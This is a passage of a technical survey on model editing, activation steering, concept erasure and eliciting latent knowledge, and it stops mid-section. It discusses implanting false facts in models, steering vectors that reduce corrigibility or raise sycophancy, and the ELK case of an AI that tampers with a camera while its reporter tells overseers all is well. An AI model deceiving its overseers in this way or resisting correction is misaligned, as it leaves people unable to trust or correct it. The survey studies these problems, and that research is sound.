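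Across 24 false facts, AlphaEdit did poorly on generality and robustness. Prompting made models use the fact, but they often gave it up under pressure. Models trained on documents used the fact in new tasks and usually defended it. Letting Qwen3-32B reason for longer, up to 1,200 tokens, didn't consistently weaken its belief in the fact either.

Models were less consistent in treating a new fact as true when it was implausible. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, Slocum and colleagues trained probes specifically to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about recent events before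 then. The claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would probably be one of the harder ones to implant, because it contradicts so much of what a model has read.

The comparison isn't quite even. AlphaEdit takes short statements about a subject, so Slocum and colleagues had to break each description into single sentences. AlphaEdit also works without tens of thousands of documents per fact. But for someone who needs a model to act on a new fact, the evidence favours training on the documents.

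### What would a rational revision be?

All these tests assume that someone knows what an edited model should say. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that this is often unclear, because philosophers don't agree on how a rational agent should revise its beliefs. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Similarly, if it learns that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the tower could have been moved there, or it could have been built there and the 1889 World's Fair held in Rome too. An edit gives only the new sentence, with no source or reason that would help to decide between these possibilities.

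This objection is stronger for some tests than for others. If Sunak is prime minister, the prime minister's wife is Sunak's wife, so the objection doesn't explain the low scores on MQuAKE. Slocum and colleagues reduce the ambiguity by writing descriptions that specify which world is meant.

Hase and colleagues also doubt that language models always have beliefs to edit. A model trained on text by many authors may represent what different people would say, so it is unclear whose belief an edit changes. Training for truthful answers may give a model a more unified view, but nobody knows how much. Even then, predicting the next word in a fixed collection of text doesn't teach a model how to revise its beliefs, so there is little reason to expect a few training steps on one sentence to revise them rationally.

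To make the question precise, they built an artificial world in which the right answer can be calculated. They trained a model with 83 million parameters on sentences in which some properties depend on others, as a person's occupation depends on their education. If $u$ is a possible place of education and $d$ an occupation, an ideal Bayesian reasoner assigns

$$P(d) = \sum_u P(d \mid u)\,P(u)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that after an edit a person has a 95% chance of having attended a school of architecture and a 5% chance of having attended a film school. Suppose also that 60% of the architecture students and 2% of the film students become architects. The probability that the person is an architect should then be 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 57%.

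Hase and colleagues edited a tiny model with a small LoRA update, after which it gave the new answer every time. But when the edit should also have changed the most likely answer about a property that depends on the edited fact, the model was right in only 1% of cases. The edit also failed to raise the probability of the edited statement followed by "is true". A larger model might do better, since this one had not learned what words such as "not" and "or" mean even before the edit.

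## What can be changed by editing activations instead of weights?

Researchers can change a model's activations while it runs, leaving its weights alone. This suits broad properties of the output, such as topic, tone or truthfulness, whereas weight editing is usually used for single facts. Steering adds a vector to the activations to strengthen or weaken a property, while erasure tries to remove information about the property from them.

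### Steering with a difference of means

The standard recipe needs a set $D^+$ of examples that show the property and a set $D^-$ of examples that lack it. The researcher runs the model on both, records the activations $h$ at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{h \in D^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{h \in D^-} h, \qquad h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha v$$

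The first formula gives the steering vector $v$. The second applies it while the model generates text. The multiplier $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value reverses the steering direction.

Suppose a layer's activations have two entries. Polite texts give (2, 1) and (0, −1), and rude ones give (0, 1) and (−2, −1). The averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference is $v = (2, 0)$. Adding $v$ to (0, 1) gives (2, 1), and adding it to (−2, −1) gives (0, −1), so both rude activations become polite ones. But if $v$ is first multiplied by $\alpha = 5$, (0, 1) becomes (10, 1), far from anything in the sample.

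A probe would find a different direction, $w = (1, -1)$, which separates the texts perfectly because the first entry minus the second is 1 for both polite texts and −1 for both rude ones. But adding $2w$ to (0, 1) gives (2, −1), which resembles none of the four activations. The best direction for detecting a property can therefore be a poor one for changing it, which may help explain why adding a probe's direction did so little in Xun's experiments on Pythia.

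### From one pair of prompts to automated pipelines

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) steered models with a vector computed from a single pair of prompts, a method they call activation addition. When they added the vector for "Love" minus "Hate", a model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful". Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2 XL raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%.

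The two prompts in a single pair also differ in ways unrelated to the property. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce this noise. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question but end with different answer letters, one for the behaviour and one for its opposite. Computing a vector took less than five minutes on one GPU. Adding a vector for sycophancy made Llama 2 7B Chat praise a user's plan to eat only dessert, and subtracting it made the model advise against the plan.

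On held-out multiple-choice questions about corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept changes to itself, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57. Adding a steering vector to the model's activations raised this to 0.83, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.45. An instruction in the system prompt raised it to 0.79 without steering and to 0.93 when combined with adding the vector. Steering worked less well for sycophancy. Even adding the sycophancy vector lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.56.

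Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, made activation editing part of a wider top-down programme, which starts from representations of concepts such as honesty or emotion instead of from neurons and circuits. They call locating and monitoring a representation "reading", and changing it "control". To read a concept, they ask the model how much of it a text contains, record activations for many texts, and fit a direction to the differences between those activations. They report that a version of control without labelled data raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points.

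Later pipelines also automate the choice of examples. Anthropic's persona vectors, from 2025, start from a written description of a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. As The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors* explains, the vector comes from comparing activations when the model displays the trait with activations when it doesn't. Developers can use the vector to steer the model and to monitor it for unwanted traits, which, according to VentureBeat's *New persona vectors from Anthropic*, can appear in response to a user's prompts or as a side effect of training. Anthropic's later *Assistant Axis* maps many personas in open-weight models and finds one direction associated with helpful, professional characters. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) automates a narrower task, moving a model from one word to another. It builds the contrasting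 prompts itself and measures the damage from steering by the model's perplexity on unrelated text.

### Erasing a concept with LEACE

Erasure has a stricter aim, which is that nobody should be able to read the concept from the activations afterwards. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, solved this problem for linear classifiers. (The name stands for least-squares concept erasure.)

Their central result is that linear classifiers can learn nothing useful about a concept if and only if every group has the same mean activation. A linear classifier's average score on a group equals its score at the group's mean. For the usual convex loss functions, the average loss on a group is at least the loss at that average score. So if the means are equal, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the activations.

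An eraser thus has to make the means equal, and LEACE does so with the smallest average squared change. For two groups whose means differ by $v$, its formula reduces to

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}\, v$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the activations. The table applies this and two simpler methods to the polite and rude texts:

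| Activation | Probe direction removed | Mean difference removed | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), polite | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (0, −1), polite | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| (0, 1), rude | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (−2, −1), rude | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |

Removing the probe's direction leaves the means at (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), so a new probe can still detect the concept. The older method that Elazar and colleagues used had to repeat the step many times for this reason. The simple projection and LEACE both equalise the means, but the average squared change is 2 for the simple projection and 1 for LEACE. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that these two methods are equivalent when the activations have zero mean and an identity covariance matrix, which makes erasing with a steering vector a special case of LEACE.

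The smaller change can alter an experiment's conclusions. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of the older method removed 360 and still left some of the information recoverable by a classifier. The older method had its largest effect on word prediction at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so some of the older method's effect probably came from removing unrelated information.

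They also erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. A linear classifier could then predict gender only at chance level, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between how often the profession classifier recognised men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the edited representations.

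In a further test, they erased part of speech at every layer, fitting each eraser after applying the ones before it. The loss of Llama 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. The loss of Pythia 12B rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Losing part-of-speech information alone shouldn't make a model worse than that predictor, so the intervention must have disrupted other things too.

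### What a linear eraser leaves behind

Two groups of activations can have the same mean and still be distinguishable. Suppose one group has the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the other has (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both means are (0, 0), so LEACE has nothing left to remove. But multiplying the two entries of any activation still reveals its group, because the product is 1 in the first group and −1 in the second.

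The guarantee also covers only expected loss, not accuracy. No linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than the constant prediction, but a straight line can still put three of these four points on the correct side. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly points out that equal means don't ensure that a linear score ranks the groups at chance.

The MLP layers of a network are nonlinear, so later layers may recover information that a linear probe can't. Belrose and colleagues left open whether training would encode an erased concept in such a form. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found that it can. They trained an image model to classify birds in pictures where the background, land or water, always matched the type of bird, then used LEACE to erase the background at layer 9. A new linear probe trained at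 that layer scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance, but nonlinear probes scored above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could detect the background again. After the erasure, activations for land and water backgrounds had the same mean but differently oriented covariances, and the later layers converted that difference into a linear one.

This was a demanding test because the background perfectly predicted the right label during training. A model with fixed weights can't adapt to the eraser in this way, though it may already encode the concept nonlinearly.

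Nonlinear erasers exist, but *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that training against a nonlinear classifier can be unstable and often leaves some of the concept behind. It proposes a method whose guarantees depend on accurate reconstruction and statistical independence. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

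### One vector, different effects

Steering that works on average can still fail on many inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested Panickssery and colleagues' method on 40 datasets. For each question, they varied the vector's multiplier from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the slope of the model's preference for the target answer. In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions, so the vector pushed the model away from the intended behaviour on those questions.

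Part of the variation came from the test format. Some vectors worked better when the target answer was option A, others when it was B, even though the researchers had balanced the letters in the training data. Vectors usually carried over to new prompts, but less reliably when the unsteered model behaved differently under the old and new prompts. This is a problem for steering because its purpose is to produce behaviour the model doesn't normally show.

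Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked in 36 similar datasets for signs that steering would be unreliable. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences within the training pairs had a high cosine similarity to their average. For example, differences of (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) average to (1, 0), and each has a similarity of 0.995 to that average. Differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3) have the same average, but their similarity to it is only 0.32. Steering was also more reliable when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the vector. Both checks use only the training activations, so a researcher can run them before steering.

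Stronger steering also damages the text, so Panickssery and colleagues limited their multipliers. Turner and colleagues reduced the toxicity score of OPT, an open model from Meta, from 0.134 to 0.112, but its disfluency score rose from 8.9 to 13.8.

### AxBench

Multiple-choice tests can't detect such damage, and early studies compared few methods. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested a dozen methods on 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 144 training examples per concept. The models had to follow ordinary instructions while working the concept into their answers. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency, and the overall score is their harmonic mean.

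A separate test measured how well methods detect a concept in a text, with 0.5 as chance:

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

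The probe detects concepts about as well as any method but is among the worst at steering. Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 trains one direction for both tasks and steers much better. LoReFT counts as fine-tuning in the benchmark, but it also edits activations, using a small learned transformation. The poor scores therefore reflect a weakness of simple fixed vectors more than of activation editing in general.

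The comparison may somewhat underrate the difference of means. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples and the Gemma models wrote the negative ones, so the vector may partly encode the difference between GPT-4o mini's writing and Gemma's. Wu and colleagues also took their concepts from automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features, and they acknowledge that poor labels partly explain the autoencoders' scores.

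*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) followed up on the labels by matching features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. It also chose a separate strength for each feature. On several of the sites, steering Gemma-2-9B with these features came close to AxBench's LoRA score. Prompting also improved with the simpler tags and stayed ahead. The features also benefited from selection, because the pipeline kept only the 50 best matches per site, whereas a user who wants a particular concept may find no good feature for it. As of May 2026, the gap between sparse autoencoders and fine-tuning had narrowed, but prompting was still the better choice for simply adding a concept to an answer.

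### Predicting which feature will steer

Even a well-labelled feature may have no effect on a given answer. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two features that both respond to the word "green" and directly favour green-related output tokens. Suppressing one changed nothing, but when they suppressed the other, an Anthropic model answered that grass is red.

The two features differ in which later features they connect to. The first feeds features for the hexadecimal colour codes used in web pages, while the second feeds features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". This suggested that the first feature should matter when the model is asked for a hex code. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and suppressed the first feature, the answer changed from the code for green to the code for blue.

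They then built ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates using different information about each. A score of 0 means that it always ranked the right feature first, and random ordering would average 0.5:

| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
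| Those texts and the output tokens it favours | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing. Downstream connections helped, but the best score is still far from 0, and ten groups is a small sample. Goel and colleagues present the result as preliminary.

### Steering compared with weight editing

Steering is easy to undo because the model returns to its original behavior when the researcher stops adding the vector. It also avoids the build-up of small errors that ruins models after thousands of weight edits. But someone has to apply the vector on every run, which requires access to the model's activations, whereas a weight edit is included in every copy of the edited model.

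A developer could make a successful steering vector permanent, because adding the same vector at every position on every run is equivalent to changing a constant term in the layer's weights. Steering vectors and weight edits such as ROME differ more in when they take effect. A ROME edit acts mainly when the input produces a particular key, such as the one for the Eiffel Tower. A fixed steering vector is added whatever the input, so a vector that makes a model mention Rome will do so in answers about the Louvre as well.

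## Can a model's knowledge be found without labelled answers?

Most probes and steering vectors need labelled examples. Labels are easy to get for politeness or part of speech, but not for questions whose answers nobody can check. For example, a model might represent whether a long program is safe when no engineer can tell. Asking the model may not help, because training rewards answers that people judge to be correct, and these can differ from what the model represents. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described the problem of extracting latent knowledge, which is information that a model represents internally, whether or not its output states it. The problem is often called ELK.

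### Two reporters with the same training score

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. The system includes a predictor that takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. People watch the predicted video and approve plans that seem to keep the diamond safe. But a plan might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, or it couldn't have predicted the video.

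Developers could add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on simple scenes where people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both get every training question right. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. If the system finds a trick that no viewer would notice, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that all is well. It isn't clear which reporter ordinary training would produce. If the training labels contain human errors, the human simulator fits them better.

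Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this worry into a theorem. They call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the value that the system itself considers most probable. Answering $y$ is honest if, for every alternative $\hat{y}$,

$$P_A(Y = y \mid o) \ge P_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid o)$$

Here $Y$ is the variable in question, $o$ is what the system observes, and $P_A$ is the system's own probability estimate. Rewarding true answers may fail to train honesty, even though in suitable environments a capable enough system is honest exactly when it is truthful. If the evaluators make no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, a training strategy that doesn't favour any one of the systems that perform optimally in training may produce one that simulates the evaluators. If the evaluators make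 learnable mistakes during training, every optimal system simulates the evaluators.

When training feedback is perfect, the theorem shows only that the bad outcome is possible. It applies to strategies that judge a system by its behaviour. Two systems that behave identically in training can have different activations, so a method that reads activations could in principle tell them apart.

### Contrast-consistent search step by step

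Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to read answers from activations without using labels or the model's output. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

1. Turn each question into a contrast pair, two versions of one statement that differ only in the answer asserted. For example, $x^+$ is "Are cats mammals? Yes" and $x^-$ is "Are cats mammals? No".
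2. Run the model on both and record the activations at the last token.
3. Normalise each side separately, by subtracting the average of all "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and likewise for "No".
4. Train a linear probe, which turns a normalised activation into a probability $p$ that the statement is true.
5. Answer each question with the average of $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities for the two statements.

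Without step 3, the probe could learn which word the statement ends with. Suppose one entry of the activation is 11 for "Yes" and −11 for "No" on a question whose answer is yes, and 9 and −9 on a question whose answer is no. The averages are 10 for "Yes" and −10 for "No". Subtracting these averages leaves 1 and −1 for the first question, and −1 and 1 for the second. The entry is now positive for both true statements and negative for both false ones.

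The probe's training loss for one pair is

$$L = \big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second, the confidence loss, is small when at least one of the probabilities is close to zero. The table gives the loss for several possible outputs on the pair about cats:

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
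|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

In the first row, the average of 0.80 and 0.70 is 0.75, so the answer is yes. CCS needs both consistency and confidence because a probe could be consistent by always outputting 0.5, or confident by calling every statement false. The last two rows have the same loss even though they give opposite answers about whether cats are mammals. CCS therefore sorts statements into two groups without establishing which group is true.

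### Accuracy with and without misleading prompts

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, which covered sentiment, topics, inference, story completion and general questions. They compared CCS with the model's own answer (zero-shot), calibrated so that each label came up half the time, and with a supervised probe that had the right labels:

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot (%) | CCS (%) | Supervised probe (%) |
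|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |
| Average without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The average excludes T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS gained 4 points over zero-shot, but more than half of that gain came from T5. CCS's results also varied less between wordings of the prompt, with an average standard deviation of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for zero-shot.

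Burns and colleagues treated as "true" whichever of the two groups gave the higher accuracy on the test set. This uses one bit of label information per test set and means CCS can never score below 50%, whereas the zero-shot baseline can. They describe a way to choose without labels but didn't use it in these tests.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" also tests whether CCS still works when a model's output becomes unreliable, by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before the prompt. This hardly affected most models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A method that finds knowledge should hold up in this way, but the evidence comes mainly from one model, and the test gave that model no incentive to hide the right answers.

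### Any yes-or-no property fits

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss has no special connection to truth. Take any property $h$ that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question has an even number of words. Define a probe by

$$p^+ = h, \qquad p^- = 1 - h$$

If $h = 1$, then $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$, so the loss is $(1 - 1)^2 + 0^2 = 0$. If $h = 0$, then $p^+ = 0$ and $p^- = 1$, and the loss is $(0 - 0)^2 + 0^2 = 0$. The probe has the lowest possible loss, and it answers every question with $h$.

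For their second theorem, Farquhar and colleagues take any trained probe and replace $p^+$ with $1 - p^+$ and $p^-$ with $1 - p^-$ wherever the probe's answer differs from some arbitrary property. On the pair about cats, this would turn (0.80, 0.30) into (0.20, 0.70). The consistency loss stays at 0.01, but the original confidence loss changes from 0.09 to 0.04 because it rewards values near zero and not values near one. They consider this a flaw and use the smallest of $p^+$, $p^-$, $1 - p^+$ and $1 - p^-$ instead. The corrected confidence loss is 0.04 for both versions, so it can't distinguish the original probe from the arbitrary one.

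The theorems show that such probes exist, but a linear probe may not be able to compute an arbitrary property from the activations, and training may not find a probe that can. The features CCS finds therefore depend on what the model represents most prominently, which has to be determined by experiment.

### Probes that find a distractor

Farquhar and colleagues used CCS with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They then added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to chance. Two simpler unsupervised methods, principal component analysis and clustering, separated the prompts by the added word. The CCS results depended on the random starting point, but many of the 50 probes predicted the added word perfectly.

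In a more realistic version, the prompt included a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion well but the review's sentiment poorly. This may be because exactly one statement in each contrast pair agrees with Alice, just as exactly one is true. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may detect only whether two words in the prompt match, rather than what Alice believes.

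A third experiment left Alice's opinion implicit. The examples in the prompt showed Alice classifying texts correctly, except for those about companies, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give, though they still did well on other topics.

The distractors worked less well on a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, so the researchers repeated Alice's opinion several times to get a clear effect. A supervised probe worked well in all the experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers. But without labels, a developer couldn't tell whether a probe had found the right answers or Alice's opinion.

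Consistency also seems to contribute little to CCS's success. Scott Emmons pointed out in 2023 that taking the main direction of variation in the differences between paired activations is 97 to 98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments. That method doesn't use the consistency loss, which suggests that CCS's success comes mostly from the contrast pairs.

### Few candidates or many

Burns had anticipated that a model would also represent other things that behave like truth, especially what a human would say. He argued in 2022 that there should be only a few such features, because it is rarely useful for a model to represent what, say, Bill Gates would think about a random statement. A researcher could then find them all by finding one, looking for another that is uncorrelated with it, and so on, and would need only three bits of information to choose among eight candidates.

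Some of that information might not require labels. Burns gives the example of questions that only a superhuman model could answer. A feature for what humans believe should give probabilities close to 50% on these questions, while a feature for what the model believes should give probabilities closer to 0% or 100%.

Farquhar and colleagues disagree with Burns about how many features in a model would pass a logical test for knowledge. They argue that representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and that all of these would pass any such test. Burns's test also assumes that the alternative to the model's belief is uncertainty, but a superstition can be as confident as a fact. Neither side counted these features in a real model, so the disagreement is unresolved. Burns didn't claim that the original experiments could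 separate a model's beliefs from what a human would say.

### CCS as an eigenvalue problem

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) found that the confidence loss does more than rule out the trivial solution of 0.5, which was its intended role. On five datasets where CCS works well with Llama-2 7B, training with the consistency loss alone gave accuracies of 60 to 70%, compared with 87 to 100% for full CCS. Ruling out the trivial solution by other means didn't fix the lower accuracy. Training with the confidence loss alone still gave 81 to 100%.

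Schouten and Bloem explain that activations hardly vary along some directions. A probe that uses such a direction gives every statement a probability near 0.5, so the two probabilities in each pair add up to about one without carrying any information. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions along which activations vary a lot. They therefore propose looking for directions that are consistent relative to how much the activations vary.

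Let the rows of $X_+$ and $X_-$ be the normalised activations of the two sides. One version of their method solves

$$(X_+^{\top}X_- + X_-^{\top}X_+)\,v = \nu v$$

and takes the direction $v$ with the most negative eigenvalue $\nu$. If $s_i^+$ and $s_i^-$ are the scores of pair $i$ along $v$, and $v$ has length one, the eigenvalue equals $2\sum_i s_i^+ s_i^-$. It is strongly negative when the two statements in each pair get large scores of opposite sign.

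Suppose the activations for one question are (2, 3) and (−2, 3), and for another (−2, −3) and (2, −3). Multiplying the first entries in each pair gives −4 for both questions, so the eigenvalue is −16. Multiplying the second entries gives 9 for both, so the eigenvalue is 36. The first entry changes with the answer, and the second could represent something the two statements share, such as their topic. An entry that is always close to zero would have an eigenvalue close to zero, so the method would ignore it.

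A second version divides by the variance instead of subtracting it. Both versions match CCS where CCS is reliable, and neither needs a random starting point. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, CCS accuracy at the answer token ranged from 49% to 90% over 30 starting points, while the eigenvalue method gave 82%.

The full list of eigenvalues is also a useful check, because a single outlier means that the contrast pairs isolate one feature. On COPA, which asks which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third, two eigenvalues stood out. The top direction predicted the right answer only about half the time, while the second had 70% accuracy. Schouten and Bloem read the statements with the most extreme scores on the top direction and found that it tracked sentiment, such as "I confronted him" against "I smiled at him". Nobody had planted this distractor,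 and recognising it required a person to read the examples.

### One truth direction or several

A truth direction is a direction that separates true statements from false ones. Schouten and Bloem needed three directions at right angles to describe truth and negation together, even for simple statements about which country a city is in. One separated true statements from false ones, one tracked whether the statement would be true without the word "not", and one tracked whether "not" was present. This agrees with earlier work by Bürger and colleagues, and is one reason a probe trained only on affirmative statements might fail on negated ones.

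Different tasks also seem to use different directions. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) trained supervised classifiers to detect a model's errors from its activations at the answer tokens. The classifiers detected errors better than existing methods, but carried over only between tasks that need similar skills. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed directions for science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA. In two of the three models they compared, these directions were almost at right angles, with cosine similarities below 0.15 in absolute value.

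This makes it less likely that a truth direction found on easy questions will also work on questions nobody can answer, which may need a different direction.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a group that includes Burns, kept the aim of working without labels but gave up reading activations. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), uses only the probabilities that a pretrained model gives to possible labels. It searches for a set of labels such that the model can predict each one from all the others. For a labelled set $D$, the score is

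$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

where $y_i$ is the label of example $x_i$, $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The logical rules are simple, for instance that two different answers to the same sum can't both be right. Without them, giving every example the same label would score well.

Suppose a model predicts each of three labels from the other two, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. The logarithms of these probabilities sum to −0.43. A different labelling with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 has a sum of −2.12, so the first labelling scores higher. The hope is that labels predict each other well when they all follow a concept the model already has.

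Nobody can test every possible labelling of a thousand examples, so the algorithm searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and give it the label that the model considers most likely in view of the rest.
3. Repair any contradictions this creates.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep it only with a certain probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.

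The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the labels it had produced. On TruthfulQA and on judging solutions to school mathematics problems, the fine-tuned model performed as well as one fine-tuned on the correct labels. On judging which of two answers is more helpful and harmless, it performed better than one trained on labels from individual human annotators.

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on a task that people do poorly, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. Human annotators were right 60% of the time, and ICM reached 80%, as high as training with the true labels. They also trained a version of Claude 4 Sonnet as an assistant, using a reward model based on ICM labels. On average, it scored about as well as a version trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

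These practical results are much stronger than those of CCS, but ICM, like CCS, finds whatever concept is most prominent for the model. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this with a dataset in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. ICM also doesn't solve the problem with the diamond, because the direct translator and the human simulator would each produce labels that predict one another. In the test with blog posts, there was a true answer to compare ICM's labels with.

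### Do activations hold more than the output?

Reading activations is worthwhile only if they contain information that the output doesn't. In 2025, researchers proposed a way to measure whether they do. For a given question, they define knowledge as the share of pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer in which a scoring method ranks the correct one higher. They measure external knowledge by scoring answers with the model's output probabilities, and internal knowledge by scoring them with its activations. If the output probabilities rank 50% of the pairs correctly and the activations rank 70% correctly, the model has hidden knowledge, with a relative gap of 40%. The researchers found an average relative gap of 40% in three open-weight models answering questions from memory. In some cases, a model ranked the right answer above every wrong one internally but never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

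*Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports a similar gap for statistics about places and companies. A linear model trained on activations and a few dozen known values often estimated a statistic more accurately than the language model's written answer did, particularly for less common statistics. The result held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including a reasoning model. The method also worked without known values for the statistic in question, by learning from other statistics.

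The size of the gap seems to depend heavily on the baseline. Armstrong and colleagues used 50 labelled questions to compute the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers, then chose the answer whose activations lay furthest along this direction. In five models with one to eight billion parameters, this beat the models' own choices by up to 32 percentage points on two sets of exam questions, and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA. But they counted as a model's choice the answer whose full text it assigned the highest probability, which is a weak baseline. With this method, Gemma-2-2B scored only 44.4% on science questions.

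The gains were probably largest on TruthfulQA because its wrong answers are popular misconceptions, and a model trained to imitate text tends to assign these a high probability.

Other studies from 2026 compared activations with stronger baselines and found a small advantage or none:

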